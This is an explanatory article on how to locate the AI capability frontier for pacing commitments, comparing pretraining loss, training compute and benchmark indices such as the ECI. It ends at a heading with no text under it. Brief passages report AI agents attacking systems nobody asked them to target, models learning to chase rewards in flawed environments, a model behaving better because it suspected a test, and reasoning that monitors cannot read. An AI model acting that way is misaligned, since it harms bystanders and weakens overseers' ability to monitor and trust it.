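# How to measure the AI capability frontier for promises not to advance it

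## What it means to promise not to advance the frontier

The AI capability frontier is the highest level of ability that any model in a stated set has reached on a stated measure. Some AI developers have promised not to advance it, or to take extra precautions whenever they do. They worry that a more capable model brings dangers nobody has yet dealt with, and that a company that pulls ahead leads its rivals to hurry. Checking such a promise requires locating the frontier, and developers, forecasters and outside evaluators disagree about how to do that.

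Anthropic made a promise of this sort on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full rule, which is hardly longer than this summary. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security teams may use the new model from the first day. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, and *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin,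 2026) reports that it may grow longer.

Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. The legal wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", whereas Anthropic's own applies to a model that advances the frontier, without the word "significantly". He defines neither condition in these passages, and does not state whether a model must beat Anthropic's previous best or everybody's, on which tests, or by how much. He probably means new generations of models, not minor updates, but that is a guess.

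Other steps in the essay apply at different points in a model's life. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. It also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring. It delayed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to release, but Amodei's own paragraph, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), ties them to training. The difference matters because Anthropic can keep training better models during a pause on release, which limits only what customers can use.

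The November essay continues *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. Amodei argued there that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and he pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm it, not that training should halt. He proposed first embedding evaluators in each company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then attempting an agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the first step.

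In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement's signers, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies including Amodei, wrote that the world lacks such tools today.

The delay from a 14-day wait depends partly on what triggers it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it applies to every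 incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. If only large jumps triggered the wait, the delay would presumably be shorter.

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their estimate is not independent of the project's. Häggström multiplies 14 days by six generations of Claude to get 84 days, and finds the offer so inadequate that he would rather Anthropic stopped altogether. Lifland also wants more, but he calls the 14 days non-negligible and values the practice. He expects less delay from the six-week pause in training, only two or three days, because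 Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

### How developers train and test a model

Most claims about the frontier rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, or faults in real software that a model has to repair. Anyone can compare the scores of two models that attempt the same tasks. But a benchmark covers only the abilities its tasks require, and it stops distinguishing strong models once they all score near the top. Researchers have therefore proposed other measures, including an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of task a model can finish, and how well the model predicts text.

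That last measure comes from the two stages in which developers train a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants. A measure that covers only pretraining leaves out what models learn in the second stage.

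The two stages also complicate the 14-day rule, whose clock starts "after training". A company can put one pretrained model through several rounds of reinforcement learning, producing a series of models that are each slightly better than the last. Amodei's sentence could be read either way on whether each of these models restarts the clock.

Even a finished model's scores vary with the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, the computing budget for each task and any extra tuning. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test obtained and the score the model could reach with better elicitation. A developer can use this gap to bias a comparison. A company that wants to avoid triggering its own promise has a reason to test its rival's model more thoroughly than its new one. It has the opposite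 incentive when it advertises the new model to customers.

Outsiders can test only the models they can access. The public frontier is the frontier among models that outsiders can use, while the internal frontier also counts models that developers have trained but not released. The two differ when a company withholds a model. For example, Anthropic's pause on general release may leave the public frontier unchanged for some weeks while the internal frontier advances.

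### Three kinds of promise

A promise is frontier-relative if its trigger or its limit depends on how a developer's model compares with other models. In the strictest version, the developer releases, or even trains, nothing better than what somebody else already has. Arguments over what Anthropic promised in its early years are mostly about a commitment of this type. Such a commitment is hard to reconcile with the strategy Amodei describes now, which holds that a careful company can move the rest of the industry towards better practice and has the most influence when it is ahead. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and calls this a real tension.

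A developer can instead accept that it will sometimes advance the frontier and promise to take extra steps when it does. The 14-day wait is a promise of this type. It doesn't forbid any model, and it applies only to the developer in the lead. A company in second place that adopted the same wording would not have to wait, however dangerous its model, until it took the lead.

Some promises depend on what rivals do, such as slowing down if they slow down, or keeping safeguards at least as strong as theirs. Häggström takes Amodei's position to be that Anthropic would accept the wait of 60 to 90 days alongside OpenAI and the others but will not adopt it alone. Waiting alone is a commercial risk. Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that held back for two or three months after each new model could lose a good part of its lead. But every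 company can keep a conditional promise without slowing down, because each is waiting for another to move first.

A fixed threshold applies at a stated level of ability or danger, regardless of what other developers have done. Amodei's essay also proposes one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants the law to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching gains in safety and security. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Those limits would compare AI with people rather than with other companies' models.

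### Four choices, and an invented example

Anyone who drafts a frontier-relative promise has to decide which models to compare, on what measure, by what margin, and who judges. These choices can determine whether a release breaks the promise. In a hypothetical example, Lab A has a public model that scores 60 on some index and an unreleased model that scores 70, while Lab B has a public model that scores 65. Lab A then releases a new model that scores 66.

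| Models in the comparison | Best score before the release | New model's lead | If any gain counts | If only a gain of 3 points or more counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public models | 65 | +1 | Advances the frontier | Does not |
| Lab A's own public models | 60 | +6 | Advances the frontier | Advances the frontier |
| All public models and Lab A's unreleased model | 70 | −4 | Does not | Does not |

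**Which models.** If Lab A promised to stay behind the best public model, its release broke that promise by one point. If it counts its own unreleased model as part of the frontier, it can truthfully say the release advanced nothing, because it had already moved the internal frontier to 70. Anthropic's rule counts from training, not release. Under a rule like that, the clock should have started when Lab A finished the model, perhaps months before outsiders heard of it. Lab B may have an unreleased model of its own at 75, in which case Lab A's 70 didn't advance the internal frontier either, though Lab A couldn't have known that.

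Whether a lab has kept its promise can depend on the measure. Suppose a coding benchmark gives Lab B's public model 80 and Lab A's new model 74. Lab A leads on the index but trails on coding, so it would have kept a promise to stay behind in coding but broken one to stay behind on every measure. Elicitation can also change the result, even if no model changes. If better tools would raise Lab B's public model from 65 to 67 on the index, Lab A's one-point lead disappears.

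**By what margin.** Test scores are noisy. If repeated runs of the same test differ by two points, a one-point lead means very little, which is a reason to count only leads above some margin. But a margin lets small steps through. If the margin is three points and each release is measured against the best model before it, the two labs could take the public frontier from 65 to 67, then 69, then 71, without any release counting as an advance. One remedy is to measure each new model against the level at which the promise last applied. The model at 69 would then count, because it is four points above the starting level of 65.

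Whether a lab has advanced the frontier depends partly on who judges, because a judge can use only the scores it can see. An outside tester with access only to public models would put the frontier at 65 and find that Lab A had advanced it. Lab A's own staff know about the model at 70 and can pick the comparison that suits them. An evaluator embedded in Lab A could confirm the 70 but wouldn't see Lab B's 75, so only someone with access to both companies could locate the internal frontier. Johnson reports that Amodei, in his proposed law, would like Congress to empower the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei names no judge in the passage that sets out the 14-day wait, which in practice leaves the first decision with Anthropic.

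Within hours of the essay, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post raised a version of this problem, asking how anyone could tell the six-week delay from a natural lull, in which a company that had just finished pretraining would be spending its computing power on the second stage anyway. Another replied that such a public statement would invite a whistleblower if it were false. That may be right about a training run that secretly went ahead in November, because employees would notice it. The threat of a whistleblower helps less with the 14-day wait, which a company could break by privately deciding that a new model did not count as an advance.

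## The case for pretraining loss and computing power

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before the run begins, and can measure during pretraining how well the model predicts text. Some people who want to slow AI development would use these two figures to locate the frontier, because benchmark scores arrive later and depend on who runs the test and how.

The best-known proposal to measure AI capability by prediction comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, or equivalently by loss, and to use the comparison in shared safety standards. In Kaplan's restatement, each lab would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular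 milestone. These limits are fixed thresholds, but the loss figures could also support a frontier-relative promise if labs published them in comparable form. OpenAI published its own, although Pachocki concedes that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

Pachocki holds that the many techniques developers use to make a model useful mostly harness intelligence it already gained in pretraining. If he is right, a measure of prediction is more informative about a model than a test of any particular skill. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives his other reasons. Loss summarises broad ability in one number and distinguishes strong models for longer than benchmarks do. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

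### How to calculate loss, and why labs' figures differ

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, defines the surprisal of the token that actually follows as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token that the model thought certain has a surprisal of zero, and an unlikely one has a high surprisal. Loss is the average over a text of T tokens:

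loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Greene uses base-2 logarithms, which give surprisal in bits. A compression program using the model's predictions would need about that many bits to store the token, so better predictions allow better compression.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 as it reaches each one. The surprisals, using natural logarithms, are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92. They add up to 3.22, so the loss is 0.80 and the perplexity is about 2.2. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. If further training raises the second probability to 0.4 and the last to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.63 and the perplexity to 1.9.

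Suppose another lab's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the same text into two tokens instead of four. If that lab's model also gives the whole text a probability of 0.04, it predicts the text as well as the original model did. But the total surprisal of 3.22 is averaged over two tokens, so the loss is 1.61 and the perplexity is 5. The lecture notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn against comparing models with different vocabularies for this reason. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. If the text is 16 characters long, both models have a loss of 0.20 per character.

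The choice of test text is harder to correct for. Computer code is often more predictable than a novel, and a model that saw the test text during training will predict it much better than similar text it hasn't seen. To get comparable figures, labs would need to agree on a text that none of them had trained on and keep it out of future training data.

Even on the same text, a model with lower loss may predict the correct token less often. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 four times in a row, its top prediction is right every time and its loss is 0.51. Suppose another model gives the correct token 0.99 three times, then gives it 0.2 and puts most of the probability on a wrong token. Its top prediction is wrong once in four times, but its loss is lower, at 0.41. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that choosing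 the model with lower perplexity does not always give the more accurate one. Their result matters most when the models being compared are close, and it is a weak reason to ignore a large fall in loss across many kinds of text.

### OpenAI's loss trend

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a part of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model has a loss of 0.732. If these losses are natural logarithms per token, the probability that OpenAI's best public model typically gives to the correct token has risen from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

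Pachocki says a model at a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Labs might set common limits at levels like these, though OpenAI observed the link between a loss and an ability only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

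Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. On the steeper line, OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.732 to the range Pachocki describes in two and a half to four months, so a limit set in that range would soon apply.

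That extrapolation may be too simple. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If so, part of the steep fall comes from a backlog of research, and the pace should ease once OpenAI has worked through it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, partly because recent models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tested them on code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI had not corrected for changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort the older part of the curve but would not obviously explain a break in 2026.

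机器之心 reports METR's finding that improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, did not speed up as much as improvement in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers offered on 5 December to explain the mismatch. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they finish, which benchmark scores can reflect but loss does not. METR reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

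### Anthropic's reply

Don't Worry About the Vase welcomed OpenAI's figures and urged Anthropic to publish its own. It complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and named an alternative. As 机器之心 reports it, his curve falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then stays flat through two more versions of Sonnet. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, is at 0.250, and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, is at 0.237. Three unreleased models from August, September and November are at 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

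Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 can't be meaningfully compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. As Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. From April to November 2026, counting the unreleased models, Anthropic's loss fell about twice as fast as its average over the previous three years, which is a clear acceleration but a much milder one than OpenAI's.

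Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, and says that a lab can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. His evidence is a set of models whose losses barely differ but whose abilities do. 机器之心 gives the figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

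| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. A promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait would have the same problem if a fall in loss triggered the wait. A company could have trained something like o1 on top of something like GPT-4o without waiting, despite a gain of more than 15 points. These examples come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved, and loss has been more informative since. But they still show that a lab can make a large advance without lowering its loss.

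Kaplan also expects a limit on loss to distort the measure. A lab under a limit would want its loss to look high, and it could raise the figure in several ways without weakening the finished model. Developers normally shrink the training updates towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, and a lab could change how it does this. It could also train partly on some objective other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. These changes need not be deliberate cheating. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a lab has no commercial reason to keep it low. By contrast, a lab that wanted a low score on a broad index of abilities would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

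Vladimir Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, posted on 30 November. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero. Such a token has infinite surprisal, so the loss on any text that includes one is also infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. An assessor would spot that trick immediately, but might struggle to show that an unusual training schedule had no good technical reason.

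Kaplan's remaining objection, about safety, is that labs unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper pretrained models. He thinks this is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of artificial environments, and a flaw in one can teach a model to chase the reward instead of doing the task properly. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that defective environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

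Kaplan cites four models that went through the same later training as evidence that pretraining has the opposite effect. Anthropic's automated audit rated their misaligned behaviour at 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. The models with stronger pretraining did better. But these are only four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be under test, so it may have behaved better just for the audit.

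Kaplan also acknowledges that stronger pretraining can make models harder to monitor. Monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. Kaplan replies that monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. His argument that limiting pretraining would make AI less safe depends partly on whether they will keep up, which is uncertain.

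The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Pachocki proposed limits on loss together with other measurements, so Kaplan's strongest points are against a limit on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of the finished model's abilities, internal tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work still involves people. He would also have embedded evaluators test unreleased models, and he links these measurements to Amodei's wait after training. The two still disagree about how much weight to give loss.

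Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. He corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of that pace came from something other than lower loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

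If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, and his worry seems right. Labs under a limit would move people and money to methods it didn't restrict, so progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than it was when they could also lower loss. His study is also relevant to Ord's suspicion about code, since he got similar results from code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

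### Limits on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute is attractive to lawmakers because a company can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run.

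The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines the models it targets relative to the frontier, but also uses a fixed amount of computing power. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This covers a company that has only caught up with the frontier, whereas Anthropic's promise covers one that moves ahead of it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can revise the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models.

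The definition in the EU's Act rises with the frontier, but the compute figure stays fixed until someone changes it. Meanwhile, researchers find better designs, data and training methods, so a given level of ability takes fewer operations each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly this happens. It places models on a common scale of ability using benchmark scores alone, then compares how much compute models needed to reach the same point on the scale at different dates. The rate of improvement it finds is higher than earlier estimates, though broadly consistent with them. A 2024 study also led by Ho found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

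At that slower rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations when a legislature chose its threshold would take an eighth as many two years later, about 1.3 × 10²⁴. A new model with that ability would then fall well below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, companies some way behind the leaders can also afford runs above 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption comes to cover models that are nowhere near the frontier.

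Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws that assumed more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. He cited growing evidence that gains from pretraining were stalling. The pretraining losses that both companies reported for 2026 make that part of his argument look dated, but the gap between compute and ability has still widened.

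IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the clearest evidence of this, a 4 December statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that a developer might stay at the frontier in future without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has argued for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for a little over two years of progress, after which the same problem returns.

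"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the totals include reinforcement learning and calls them bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a secret project could use a smaller one. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. He guesses that even with the latest methods, a model at the level of the first Fable 5 would need about that many. If he is right, the threshold still covers the most capable models for now but misses a second tier close behind them.

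Loss avoids part of this drift. When a better training method lets a model predict more accurately with the same compute, the model's loss falls, so a limit on loss accounts for the improvement, unlike a limit on compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, preferred loss to compute for this reason, though he wasn't sure loss was the right measure.

### Limits on how a company uses its chips

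A government could instead regulate what a company does with all its computing power, without capping any single run. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, makes tentative proposals of this kind. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers.

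A less drastic version would require them to spend at least 70% of it that way, and at least 25% on open safety research. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these percentages. Each company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research, which would discourage it from using that 25% to get ahead, since its rivals would see the results too. The auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

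That leaves 5% for everything else, including training new models in private. Enforcing such a rule doesn't require locating the frontier, and a company in second place faces the same restriction as the leader. But someone has to decide which category each use of compute falls into. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a classification for a closely related rule that limits the compute a company spends on improving capabilities. They want to leave room for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models, so they reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let capabilities work go uncounted. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

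That last assumption is reasonable if better algorithms come from large numbers of experiments that use a lot of compute, as Kaplan's description of AI research implies. It is weaker if much of the progress comes from a few ideas that take little compute to test. Even 5% of a large company's compute is a great deal. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might achieve 40%. Five per cent of those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. This would leave little of the 5% for experiments during that time, but the company could still train a model of the size that McCandlish describes.

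Another of the project's options uses time instead of compute, letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This wait is about 20 times as long as Amodei's and applies to every model, so nobody has to decide which ones advanced the frontier. Under the most ambitious option, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, which would have to stay below a maximum. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle and the hardest to run well.

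They do not expect anyone to pick the right shares of compute at the start. The government would measure what the companies' best models could do, including unreleased ones, and raise or lower the minimums accordingly. They suggest using a single index for this, such as the ECI, ideally with some private benchmarks so that companies could not train for the test.

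## The case for one index built from many benchmarks

A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Lifland and colleagues would use such a number to adjust their limits on computing power, and Kaplan would use one alongside pretraining loss. A promise could define the frontier as the highest index score of any model in the comparison, and a developer would then advance it by training a model that scores higher.

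Single benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to define a promise like this. A benchmark can't separate models that all score near 0% or near 100%, and Ho and colleagues point out that models now move between those extremes very fast. A promise tied to WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, would be useless today because every leading model would score close to the maximum.

Models are also tested on different benchmarks, because developers choose which results to publish and outside testers have limited budgets. Two models competing for the lead may have few results in common, and one may be ahead in mathematics while the other is ahead in coding. Someone then has to decide how much each benchmark counts. If a promise names an index, the rules for weighting benchmarks are set before the model exists, so the developer can't pick a convenient benchmark afterwards. An index also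 covers what reinforcement learning adds, which pretraining loss misses. It costs little to calculate because it mostly uses results that have already been collected.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research group Epoch AI publishes a well-documented index of this kind, the ECI. It grew out of the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues, which Google DeepMind, whose own models appear in the ranking, funded and helped to write. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Each model m has a capability C(m), and each benchmark b has a difficulty D(b) and a slope α(b). The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%:

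expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises from there. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the expected score rises from 25% for a model at 140 to 72% for a model at 150. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it rises only from 39% to 59%. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range, because its expected score takes about 35 points of capability to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with about 13 for ARC-AGI.

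Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, by finding the values that make the recorded scores most plausible. A benchmark counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Each estimate depends on the other, but both can be worked out because there are many more scores than unknowns. The original paper used 1,324 scores to estimate 255 numbers: a capability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use information about who made a model, when, or with how much computing power.

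Ho and colleagues checked how well one number per model could account for its scores on individual benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained 81% of the variation on average. This is a mild test because they had already used those scores in the fit, but it suggests that a single number captures a good deal of a model's ability. They acknowledge that ability isn't really one-dimensional.

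Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists 59 benchmarks and counts 264 models with a score, describes two corrections that Epoch first makes to the raw scores. One is for guessing. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch rescales the results to make 25% count as zero. A raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%. The other is for faulty questions. The main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43%, so Epoch treats 57% as the maximum. A raw score of 40% becomes 40 / 57, or about 70%.

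A model may have several results on the same benchmark, for example with more or less time to think. Epoch keeps the highest, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A low result from a careless test is therefore ignored if another tester gets a better one. The rule slightly favours models that people have tested many times, since the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. Epoch also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

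The scale is arbitrary. The formula depends on the difference between capability and difficulty, so expected scores would stay the same if every capability and difficulty rose by ten points, or if they all doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 at its medium setting. Every other score is relative to these two, and the scale has no maximum.

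### Comparing two models through a third

Suppose that Model X has taken only an old benchmark, scoring 73%, and Model Y has taken only a new one, scoring 50%. On raw scores X looks better. But Model Z has taken both, and scored 88% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark from the model's score, p:

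C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Z scored 88% on the old benchmark, so it is 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scored 27% on the new one, so it is 10 points below that one's. The new benchmark is therefore 30 points harder. X is 10 points above the old benchmark and Y is level with the new one, so Y is 20 points more capable than X. If Z is at 130, X is at 120 and Y is at 140.

This comparison relies on four scores. Suppose each could be off by three percentage points. That would shift X's position relative to the old benchmark by about 1.5 points, and the positions of Y and Z relative to the new one by about 1.2 and 1.5 points. It would shift Z's position relative to the old benchmark by about 3 points, because the curve is flatter at 88%. If the errors are independent, they combine to about 4 points, so Y leads X by 20 points, give or take 4. The slopes are also uncertain. If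 the old benchmark's slope were really 0.12, X would be 8 points behind Z instead of 10.

The error grows quickly as a benchmark saturates. If Z had scored 98% on the old benchmark instead of 95%, its estimated position would rise by more than nine points. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows the same effect for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, using a deliberately simple model of the ECI. A score of 50% would locate an AI model to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4 points. The most capable models are the most likely to score near the maximum, so the index is least precise at the frontier unless people keep writing harder tests.

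A real fit reduces these errors by linking models through many benchmarks at once. In November 2026, Epoch also changed how it calculates ECI scores (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). It now estimates a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average with a 90% interval. It can also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and 99% that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities depend on the formula being right and the benchmarks measuring what matters.

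### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

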